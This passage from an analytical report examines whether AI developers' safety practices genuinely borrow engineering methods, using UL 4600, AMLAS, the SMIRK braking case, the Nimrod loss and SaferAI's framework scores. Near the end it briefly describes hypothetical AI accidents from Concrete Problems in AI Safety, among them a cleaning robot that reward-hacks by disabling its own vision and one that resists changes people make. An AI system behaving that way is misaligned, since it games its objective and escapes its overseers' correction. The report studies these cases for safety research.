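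The US Navy had already divided power in a similar way in SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program. Eccles describes how the program separates the program manager, an independent technical authority, and an independent safety and quality authority. A submarine must undergo a certification audit before sea trials and unrestricted operations.

Columbia is one accident, and investigators who know the outcome can usually find the warnings. Organisations with similar faults may operate for years without a disaster. Independence also does not guarantee good judgement. In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after the Apollo 1 fire, reviewed NASA's plan to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor. It found no unacceptable new risks, but the Columbia board later concluded that the contract had made the safety system weaker and more complex. The Columbia case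 gives good reason to distrust a claim of independence until one knows who pays the reviewers and who has to answer them, though it does not prove that a separate authority would have saved the crew.

### Can a small organisation afford it?

A startup with 30 employees has no department to spare for independent review, and it may release a new version of its product every week. Its managers could reasonably object that they cannot copy arrangements made for warships and spacecraft.

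Smaller organisations can reduce much of this separation. At level 1, IEC 61508 requires only one independent person. The Department of Defense lets smaller programs staff a review team from their own organisation, provided the members are free of the program manager's influence. Someone close to the work can also have the authority to accept risks. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, a set of local rules for one test complex, lets the complex's own commander accept high risks without first consulting anyone outside. Higher safety offices receive notice within five working days, and the complex reviews each high risk every year and whenever the system changes.

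Establishing decision authority costs less than review. Before testing starts, a small company can spend an afternoon writing down which findings will delay a release and who will decide, without hiring anyone. The main expense comes if a finding later delays a product that customers are waiting for, and large companies face that expense too.

Weekly releases are harder to accommodate, because each version is a new configuration that the old acceptance may not cover. A company could limit fresh reviews to changes that affect a hazard or one of its controls. Someone other than the developer of the change would have to decide which changes those are, or most changes would soon go without review.

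Competent reviewers may be harder to find than the money to pay them. When a technology is new, most of the people who understand it may work for its developer or for competitors, so the most independent reviewers may be the least able to find a fault. A developer can help outsiders find faults by giving them time, documents and access to the system, and can protect their independence by having its board of directors, rather than the project's manager, hire them. In a very small company, where everyone's job depends on the launch, an outsider may be the only independent reviewer available.

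IEC 61508 requires a minimum level of independence for assessors, which rises with the safety integrity level. Even a company of ten people would need another organisation to assess a level 4 system it had built.

### Conditions for passing

| Result | Independent review | Decision authority tied to findings |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Competent people from outside the team examine the work before release. They have full access, and their pay and promotion do not depend on the project. The greater the possible harm, the greater their distance from the team. | A written rule names who must decide on each level of risk before anyone faces it. The findings reach that person, who can delay or stop the release and records the decision. |
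| Partly passes | Outsiders review the work, but the project pays them, limits what they see or brings them in too late to change much. | Someone has the power to stop the release, but no rule obliges the team to report its findings to that person, or obliges that person to respond. |
| Fails | The team reviews its own work, or the reviewers answer to the project's manager. | The findings go into a report or a meeting, and nobody with the power to stop the release has to act on them. |

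## Conformance to standards, and machine learning in vehicles

A company can pass the first four tests under rules it wrote itself. If its procedure covers only minor hazards, its reviewers and managers may do their jobs well and keep good records but still miss the serious hazards. To pass the fifth test, the company has to show that its work meets requirements that others wrote and published.

Vehicles are a good place to apply all five tests to machine learning, because carmakers had safety standards before they had neural networks.

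### What a claim of conformance involves

In April 2020 the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It sets requirements for the safety case rather than the vehicle, so a developer may use any sensors but must follow the standard's rules when explaining why the result is safe. Much of the document lists things a team might forget. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives as examples lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved road. Each requirement comes with prompts that range from mandatory to recommended, and developers may skip topics that do not apply to their vehicle.

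To establish conformance, the developer audits itself and an independent assessor examines the safety case. According to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team judge the technical substance. The assessor's report describes how far the developer has met the requirements but does not reveal the safety case.

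This check is weaker than people who know the UL mark from household appliances might expect. The assessor may be an employee of the developer, although Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, encourages companies to hire an outside firm. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room." A company that conforms receives no special certificate and does not have to tell anyone.

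UL 4600 also does not set a pass mark for safety or an acceptable level of risk. Its scope clause, which GlobalSpec reproduces, describes the requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A company can therefore conform by building its argument according to the rules, without achieving any particular crash rate.

Even so, a claim of conformance is much more specific than most ways developers mention standards. The table compares five possible statements.

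| Statement | What it commits the developer to | What an outsider can ask for | Result on the fifth test, if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our process is inspired by ISO 26262" | Nothing definite | Nothing definite | Fails |
| "We adapted UL 4600" | Some of the requirements, possibly in altered form | A list of the changes and the reasons for them | Partly passes if the list exists |
| "We followed published guidance" | Carrying out the steps | The documents that each step produces | Partly passes |
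| "We conform to UL 4600, second edition" | Meeting every applicable requirement and having an independent assessor check | The assessor's name, employer and conclusions | Passes if outsiders can see the conclusions |
| "An outside body certified us" | Satisfying an organisation that can refuse | The certificate and its scope | Passes |

Developers can have good reasons to adapt a standard. Lieu (2021), in slides for the self-driving company Aurora, argues that no single standard covers all of an autonomous vehicle's safety, so the company would "harmonize and adapt" several. But a company that adapts a standard chooses which requirements to keep, so an outsider needs to see which ones it dropped.

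### Standards for cars that learn

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a camera chip that overheats and stops sending images. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards in a system that is working as designed, such as software that fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat even though the camera works perfectly. ISO published a preliminary version of ISO 21448 in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

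Under ISO 21448, engineers analyse what could trigger dangerous behaviour and test the system in known hazardous situations. They then search for hazardous situations they had not thought of and estimate how likely the car is to encounter more of them. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the design and repeat the process. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks.

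Neither standard specifies what evidence would be enough for a neural network. To help with this, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process developed at the University of York. It has six stages, which can be illustrated with a car that has to notice people at a crossing:

1. *Scoping.* Engineers decide which of the car's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. From 50 metres away, for instance, it must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position.
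2. *Requirements.* They translate this into something measurable. The box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit.
3. *Data.* They specify, collect and check separate sets of data for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification.
4. *Learning.* They train the model and record the reasons for their choices.
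5. *Verification.* People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have not seen. The more critical the model, the more independent these people should be.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the model in the car, test the whole system and prepare for the model's mistakes. If a pedestrian vanishes from a few images, for example, the car can assume that the person is still there.

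At every stage the engineers also write part of the safety case, using a ready-made pattern for the argument.

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release and then stop learning. It covers only the learned component, and the engineers must supply their own targets for acceptable risk. Hawkins and colleagues use "shall" for required steps, as standards do, but they offer the document "as guidance only".

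### A worked example: SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system, and published the complete safety case for the system's learned component. The team, from Swedish companies and research institutions, built SMIRK for a driving simulator.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", compares the object with the training data and rejects it if it is too different. The software also applies a few common-sense rules, for example that pedestrians do not fly. If the object passes all these checks, the car brakes at full power.

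The team deliberately chose easy conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line.

At a workshop, the team identified two hazards: the car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something harmless, which they call ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do nothing about ghost braking. They then required the network to miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7% of images, and to make at most one false detection within 80 metres per 1,000 images. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected these requirements individually and then together. As a result, the team added two more requirements, that the network must recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance.

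The team used scripts to generate 4,928 scenarios with eight simulated people and 100 with plain shapes such as cones and cubes. They used different simulated people for training, the developers' own tests and verification. Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company, led the verification and took no part in developing the model.

In the verification images, the first network made about two false detections per 1,000 images, twice the limit. The safety cage reduced the rate to 0.15 per 1,000. But the cage also rejected some real pedestrians, so the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still inside the limit.

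This average hides a problem in the published figures. The cage caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of one figure, a male construction worker. The data include roughly 29,000 images of him at that range, so the system missed him in about 9% of them, more than the 7% that the team allowed on average. Borg and colleagues, however, single out children as the most troublesome group. Perhaps the worker's clothes differed too much from the casual and business dress in the network's training data. The system can miss some images of a person and still detect them, since the camera takes ten images a second, and the car braked for the worker in all four of the main road scenarios that included him. Outsiders can still find this weakness years later because the team kept traceable records and published them.

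The team then tested the whole system by driving the simulated car through 38 scenarios, selected from 2,754 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, but still hit a person in two of them. It never braked for the shapes in the other 13 scenarios. In one of the collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and barely slowed before the impact. Both collisions count as passes because the system is required only to brake when a collision is imminent, and braking cannot always prevent one. Three of the authors, including one from the company that led the network's development, concluded at an online meeting that the system had met its two main requirements for machine learning.

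The safety case connects all of this to one claim, that the learned component satisfies its safety requirements under the chosen conditions. Part of the argument covers development, including the data and verification, and the rest covers the component's behaviour in the car. The team explicitly assumes that the engineers set the right safety requirements for the car as a whole. AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence and argument, and the team produced them all for a car that meets one pedestrian at a time in good weather.

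Borg and colleagues acknowledge that little in the simulated scenery varied except the clouds, and that every pedestrian had the same radar signature. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also found that companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the researchers largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what.

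### Safety cases for public roads

Companies that planned to put driverless vehicles on real roads published much less. In 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The company paused its self-driving programme for nine months, Quartz reported, and in July 2019 it released what it called the industry's first safety case. It let other companies reuse the document freely.

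Within a week, Martyn Thomas objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that Uber had published only goals, and that the document did not come close to answering how safe was safe enough or what evidence would prove it (*Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, 2019). He suggested that Uber take one of the hardest goals, such as cybersecurity, and show in detail how it would meet it. He also asked why the company hadn't started from the processes of Airbus, Siemens or Boeing.

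Aurora, which bought Uber ATG in 2021, published its own framework in August of that year. The main claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this into five claims. The first three are that the vehicle is safe in normal operation, when something fails, and in cases of foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The other two are that the company corrects safety problems it discovers and that it is trustworthy. By 2024 the framework had grown to 460 claims, more than half of them about normal operation, according to slides from Aurora (2024).

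Aurora distinguishes this framework from a safety case. It says the framework sets out what the finished argument has to achieve and leaves each engineering team to decide how to achieve it. A safety case combines the framework's relevant claims with the evidence for them. When Aurora published the framework, it said it was still developing the evidence internally.

Thomas's objection therefore applies to Aurora's 2021 publication too. An outsider could check whether the claims covered the right subjects, but not whether any of them was true. Aurora may well have had thorough evidence on file, but UL 4600 would not have required it to publish any. Borg and colleagues did publish a complete safety case, though for a car that nobody will drive, whereas Aurora published only an outline for vehicles that would share the road with the public. SMIRK shows that researchers can carry out the full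 procedure on a learned component, but not that any company did so for a product.

### A hazard study of an underwater robot

Another academic demonstration used HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), which chemical engineers developed to identify how a plant could depart from its intended operation. A team of experts divides the plant into parts and combines each part's activities with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to find possible deviations, such as "no flow" or "more flow" in a pipe. The team then looks for each deviation's causes, the possible harm and a remedy.

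Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), adapted this to an underwater vehicle that finds its own way to a dock. They applied the guide words at three levels:

- *The whole vehicle.* "No action" may mean that the camera has stopped sending data and the current is carrying the vehicle off course. One remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound.
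- *The development of the model.* "Wrong label" means that someone described a training image incorrectly, which makes the model less accurate. The remedy is to check the labels.
- *The inside of the model.* "Wrong extracting" means that the network picks out the wrong features of an image, perhaps because of a poor setting.

They redefined some of the old words and added several new ones, including "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered. Because they listed these changes, another team could repeat or dispute them.

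The study stops well short of a full hazard analysis. Its tables pair causes with remedies but do not show that anyone tested a remedy on the vehicle. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that experts choose guide words subjectively, and that connecting a fault inside the model to a danger at sea remains difficult. They sketch a way to make that connection using probabilities, but the numbers in their example are illustrative. The advice for the inside of the model is also vaguer than the rest, and "using deeper layers" is hardly a safety control in the way a second guidance system is.

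The table applies the five tests to the three examples, using public evidence only.

| Test | SMIRK | Underwater HAZOP study | Aurora's 2021 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented procedure | Passes. Another team could repeat the work from the published files. | Partly passes. The steps are clear, but the links between levels are not. | Fails. It states goals and leaves the method to each team. |
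| Traceable records | Partly passes. Hazards lead to requirements and tests, but nobody formally accepted the remaining risk. | Partly passes. Hazards lead to remedies, but not to tests of them. | Fails. The claims came without evidence. |
| Independent review | Partly passes. A separate team tested the model, but the authors judged the final result. | No public evidence. | No public evidence. |
| Decision authority | Does not apply, as there was no release to stop. | Does not apply. | No public evidence. |
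| Conformance | Partly passes. The team followed AMLAS and a draft of ISO 21448, with no outside assessment of conformance. | Fails. The authors claim no standard. | At most partly passes. Aurora adapted several standards. |

### Is the fifth test fair to language models?

Before 2023 no product safety standard existed for language models, so their developers could reasonably object that they should not fail a test for not following one.

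But a standard can govern the process without mentioning the product. For example, a team building software that writes text can follow the steps of the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E. Driverless-car engineers, who also had a new technology and few precedents, already relied on such standards. According to Safe Autonomy, most teams using UL 4600 would probably combine it with either ISO 26262 or the military standard. AI developers knew about the military standard too, since OpenAI's 2022 hazard analysis of its code-writing model Codex used risk tables in the same style.

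*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes two other emerging routes to conformance: a certification scheme for machine learning processes from LNE, the French national metrology laboratory, and the European aviation regulator's first usable guidance on machine learning that assists people. The LNE scheme concerns quality rather than safety in particular, but it shows that an outside body was willing to examine how a developer builds its models.

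This reply only partly answers the objection. The military standard depends on probability estimates that nobody knew how to make for a general-purpose model, and it assigns decisions to officials that a private company does not have. A developer would have had to replace both and explain the replacements, which would earn a partial pass under the criteria above. A failure on this test is therefore weaker evidence against a language model developer in 2021 than against a carmaker that year. It still matters if a developer used the standards' vocabulary without trying to meet any of their requirements.

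### What has appeared since

Several standards bodies have since published documents on AI and safety:

- Underwriters Laboratories' standards arm issued a third edition of UL 4600 in March 2023, which added material on autonomous trucks.
- ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024. It discusses how to use AI in safety-related functions. As a technical report it informs readers but sets no requirements, so nobody can conform to it. The two bodies planned its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can contain requirements.
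- ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024.

None of these is a product safety standard for general-purpose language models, and even the vehicle standards leave much of the method open. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *The ML FMEA* (2025), complain that ISO 21448, UL 4600 and the newer documents call for rigour in machine learning without prescribing specific techniques. Most of them work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, and they are promoting their own technique, which applies FMEA to the process of building a model instead of to the model itself. At the data collection step, for example, a delay could leave the model trained on images from the wrong season. This approach avoids some of the difficulty of treating a neural network as a part that wears out. But their account of FMEA still relies on the risk priority number, which the car industry's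 own handbook had already dropped.

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current machine learning components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems, mainly because they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions and make more mistakes in rare situations, since training usually rewards a low average error. The Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and setting a level of accuracy for each, with stricter levels where a mistake would do more harm. They also recommend that a separate team write its own data requirements and collect its own data for verification.

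Some assumptions behind a learned component cannot be tested before release, however carefully the developer follows a standard. To measure how well a system recognises unfamiliar objects, engineers have to choose objects to test it on, and they cannot know in advance whether these resemble the unfamiliar objects it will meet on the road. SMIRK's safety cage rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification data, but this is weak evidence that it would reject a real unfamiliar object, such as a deer.

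## What the five tests miss and how to score a practice

A practice can appear to pass all five tests and still leave a lethal hazard in place. This happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. A team can also do careful work but appear to fail the tests because it published none of it. A fair scoring scale has to allow for both errors.

### The Nimrod safety case

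On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic system to put it out. About six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the defence secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

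Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a compartment containing a very hot air pipe. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator Britain set up after the review, adds that quite possibly nothing on the aircraft had failed. The valve that released the fuel and the pipe that ignited it both worked as designed. The danger came from putting them so close together, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts could have missed it.

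Safety cases were supposed to catch this kind of danger, and from September 2002 regulations required one for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

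Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which describes the Nimrod safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

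Some of what the analysts did write down was wrong, as the Military Aviation Authority recounts:

- They counted on a fire detection and suppression system in the compartment, which had neither.
- They believed that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines were starting. In fact crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
- They expected a fuel coupling to leak once in a million flying hours. The Nimrods had had 30 such leaks in 1988 alone.

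The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected these errors. But none of them had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed, according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Those who wrote it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

The table compares the arrangements with what people did.

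| Test | What existed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Documented procedure | A safety management plan and a programme of work in three phases | The project team did not follow its own plan. |
| Traceable records | A numbered list of hazards, with ratings and controls | BAE Systems left many hazards unresolved, and some of the controls did not exist. |
| Independent review | An adviser from a separate company | QinetiQ approved reports that it had not read. |
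| Decision authority | A project team that could reject the work and had to rate the remaining risks | The team accepted the work and called the fatal hazard tolerable. |
| Conformance | Regulations that required a safety case | QinetiQ's approval broke the relevant regulations and standards. |

A reviewer using the criteria in the earlier sections could have found some of this. Anyone who read the hazard log could have seen that H73 had no verified control and withheld a full pass for the case's records. But outsiders in 2005 did not have the log. They could have learned only that the manufacturer had done the analysis, an independent company had checked it and the ministry had accepted it, which would have seemed enough to pass all five tests.

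The imaginary fire suppression system is a harder problem. A reviewer who traced the fire hazard to its control would have found the system listed in the documents. Only someone who looked inside the aircraft or asked a mechanic would have learned that it didn't exist. The records test is good at showing whether documents agree with each other, but documents that agree can all be wrong about the machine.

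Haddon-Cave calls the general problem paper safety. One of the dozen symptoms he lists is that auditors examine how people produced a safety case, not whether it is right. He quotes a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. This criticism also applies to the five tests, which are mainly an audit of process.

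Regulators have seen similar faults in safety cases other than the Nimrod's. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, warns its inspectors about safety cases that begin with an unsupported assumption and later treat it as a fact. One example is the assumption that two safety systems are far enough apart for one to survive a fire. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them but make them shorter, write them in-house and give front-line staff a major part in the work.

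### Why organisations adopt procedures they do not follow

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures. So the company had suitable procedures, or believed it had.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offer a general explanation for such gaps. They argue that organisations often adopt a department, programme or procedure because society regards it as proper, and that this brings legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival whether or not the work improves. One of their examples is a large defence contractor, which may be paid for following agreed procedures even if its product is ineffective.

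The official procedure and the practical work then conflict. A rule written for every case fits some cases badly, and following it takes time. Dropping the rule would lose the organisation the legitimacy that came with it, so it keeps the rule and lets people work as they see fit, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate the details to professionals and do not look closely at the results. Vague goals replace measurable ones, so that a hospital undertakes to treat patients, not to cure them. Inspections become ceremonies, because a real one might expose the gap between the rule and the work. The arrangement depends on confidence that everyone else is doing their job, and outsiders often share that confidence and avoid looking too closely.

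Much of this fits the Nimrod. The aim shifted from finding hazards to producing a safety case, which is easier to complete. The project team relied on BAE Systems and did not read its reports carefully, while QinetiQ relied on the reports without reading them at all. Haddon-Cave describes officials signing off the supposedly finished work during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. They also had other worries, since the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years.

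The theory fits less well on motives. Meyer and Rowan say that people in decoupled organisations usually act in good faith, and they call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". Haddon-Cave found cynicism as well as complacency, and a company that knowingly withheld information from its customer. An outsider usually cannot tell ceremony from concealment, but the tests do not require a judgement about motives, because the work is missing in either case.

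Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces. They contrast schools with carmakers, whose customers can inspect each car. Aircraft safety is harder to judge than a car's paintwork, because a dangerous design may fly for decades before it kills anyone. The safety of a language model is harder still to judge, because language models have no comparable track record. On this theory, a developer could gain credibility from the vocabulary of safety engineering even if the methods changed nothing.

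This is a reason to check, not evidence against any particular developer. Meyer and Rowan's paper makes a theoretical argument with illustrations and does not measure how common ceremony is. It also gives no way to identify ceremony from vocabulary alone, since a developer that did the work would use the same terms.

### Careful work that leaves no trace

A company may analyse hazards thoroughly and publish nothing, perhaps to protect trade secrets or avoid liability. An outsider who treats silence as failure would misjudge the company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, when they scored twelve AI companies for the nonprofit SaferAI.

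The companies had published frameworks, written policies for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI, after a summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. A firm commitment earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores.

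The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall.

Independent oversight was especially weak. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Most frameworks left unclear who would make the final decision on major steps, such as pausing development, or who could veto them.

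These frameworks appeared too late to count for or against any practice from before 2023. They are useful here because Stelling and colleagues, who scored them, acknowledge the limits of such scores. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company with strong internal practices and few public documents might score below one with weaker practices and better documents. A company may also break its commitments. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

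The five tests also did not score how well a practice was carried out. A company could earn credit for setting a danger threshold even if it was too high to catch anything, or for hiring outside auditors even if they lacked the expertise. The Nimrod's independent adviser would probably have earned credit too.

The choice of documents also affects the result. Stelling and colleagues put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind the same score but gave Meta only 5%. Another reason for caution is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores so that readers can check them.

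Their treatment of silence makes sense for these frameworks, which are meant partly to let outsiders hold the companies to account. It would be less fair to a research paper from 2020 whose authors had never promised a full account of their company's reviews. Stelling and colleagues also gave no credit for the open-ended red teaming that Anthropic described in 2022, because it might have been an experiment that the company later dropped. The same publication is good evidence for a judgement about 2022, though it shows only that the team did the work at that time.

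### Four results and a check on substance

Silence therefore needs a result of its own. On each test, a practice can get one of four:

- *Passed.* Public evidence shows that the practice met the criteria.
- *Partly passed.* Public evidence shows that it met some of them.
- *Failed.* The developer's own account, or another reliable source, shows that the practice fell short of even a partial pass.
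- *No public evidence.* The public sources do not settle the matter.

A practice fails the test for independent review if the company reports that only the team that built the model reviewed it. If the company does not mention review, the result is "no public evidence". A test does not count if there is nothing to apply it to, as with the decision authority test for SMIRK, the simulated braking system that nobody planned to release.

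However, a company gets no credit for what it doesn't disclose. When it tells the public it has carried out an "audit", it is using that word to ask for trust, and it can show what the audit involved much more easily than its readers can.

The Nimrod shows why these results are not enough on their own. Scoring a practice also requires checking whether a finding ever changed a decision. The Military Aviation Authority points out that a safety case reduces risk only when people act on its findings. The change might be a delay, a redesign, a limit on who may use the product or a cancelled release. The finding has to come before the decision, and there should be some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different.

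SMIRK meets this condition because reviewers' comments led the team to add two requirements for the neural network. The Nimrod's hazard H73 does not meet it. Ending air-to-air refuelling would have removed the most likely source of the fuel, but the Ministry of Defence lists that step among the improvements made after the crash.

A single review may find no faults because the product is good, but that explanation becomes less convincing each time the same practice produces only good news. ONR has noticed that when a safety case falls back on expert judgement, the experts usually support the claim and see no need for further work. It tells inspectors that sound judgement must sometimes lead experts to doubt the claim or ask for more work.

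The check is also easy to satisfy with something trivial. A company could publicise a small correction and keep quiet about a serious warning it ignored, and the company is often the only source for either. A positive answer shows that the practice influenced a decision at least once, but not how much that decision mattered.

### How the results combine

The results lead to one of three verdicts:

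1. *Method.* The practice passes the test for a documented procedure and at least partly passes those for records, independent review and decision authority. At least one finding changed a decision.
2. *Partial method.* The practice at least partly passes the test for procedure or the test for records, but does not meet all the conditions for a method.
3. *Metaphor.* The practice does not even partly pass either of those two tests.

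This rule, like the tests, is an unvalidated convention. It follows from the definition of a method transfer, which has several necessary parts, so a high mark for one part cannot make up for the absence of another. Decision authority alone is not enough to count a metaphor as a partial method, because almost every company has someone who could stop a release.

No verdict requires a practice to pass the conformance test, because language model developers had no product standard to meet before 2023 and meeting one can be misleading. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, lists compliance, complexity and consensus as three "comfort blankets" that hide danger. Passing still makes a favourable verdict more credible, because the developer did not write the requirements.

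A verdict is provisional if it depends on information missing from the available documents. Documents found later could raise it from "partial method" to "method", or lower it, as the Nimrod files would have done for anyone who had trusted the public account.

An alternative is to add up points, as Stelling and colleagues do. The table shows this scoring for four examples. A pass earns one point, a partial pass earns half a point, and a failure or missing evidence earns none. Tests that do not apply are left out of the total.

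| Example | Five tests, equal weights | With the check on substance as a sixth item | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod safety case, as it looked from outside in 2005 | 100% | 83% | Partial method |
| SMIRK | 63% | 70% | Method |
| Hazard study of an underwater robot | 25% | 20% | Partial method |
| Aurora's 2021 framework | 10% | 8% | Metaphor |

The two approaches put the last three examples in the same order, so the choice between them will matter little for many practices. It matters for the Nimrod, which gets the highest score in both columns. Doubling the weight of the check on substance would put SMIRK ahead, 75% to 71%, but that weight would be hard to justify except by its result. The half points are also arbitrary, and using them means treating a ranking as a quantity, as FMEA's risk priority number does.

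Points allow finer comparisons, and Stelling and colleagues can use them to track a company's progress across versions of its framework. Totals hide differences, though. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall, but xAI scored higher on identifying risks (22% against 14%) and lower on treating them (5% against 14%).

Giving all the weight to the check on substance would identify companies that sometimes act on warnings, which is worth knowing, but it would not show whether they use an engineering method. A manager can cancel a release on a hunch, and may be right to do so. Someone who cares only about results might still prefer this weighting.

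The rule is harsh on Aurora, whose evidence was not public, so the verdict of metaphor applies only to the framework the company published. The "partial method" category is also very broad. It includes a practice that lacks only an independent reviewer, one that consists of a rough list of steps, and the Nimrod safety case, so readers need the separate test results to tell them apart.

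## Engineering terms in technical AI safety papers

AI researchers adopted many of their engineering terms in papers written for other researchers. Most of these researchers had no product to release, so they could write about "accidents" or "assurance" without anyone having to keep a hazard log or sign off on a risk.

### Accidents to an imaginary robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped to set the field's early agenda. By an accident they mean that a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Their example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

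- *Side effects.* It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- *Reward hacking.* Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to check every item.
- *Safe exploration.* While trying out ways to mop, it puts the wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- *Distributional shift.* It uses its office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

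An accident in this sense is roughly what the Department of Defense calls a mishap. A safety engineer would next log the hazard behind it, whereas Amodei and colleagues propose research ideas. One is to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings, but they point out that a robot penalised for every difference from the starting state would also resist changes made by other people. They reason carefully about this control, but they do not rate the hazard or test the control, and nobody could sign off on the robot because it is hypothetical.

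*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also sorts accidents by where in the design process something went wrong, which directs attention to the objective and the training. Dobbe's 2022 critique starts from the opposite view, that no choice of model or algorithm can make an AI system safe by itself, because safety also depends on the people and institutions around it. An analyst who agreed with Dobbe would ask who let the paper's example cleaning robot work near live sockets, who is told when it breaks a vase, and who can switch it off. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the original five problems with real cases and looks for aspects that existing frameworks neglect.

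### Margins and assurance in a new sense

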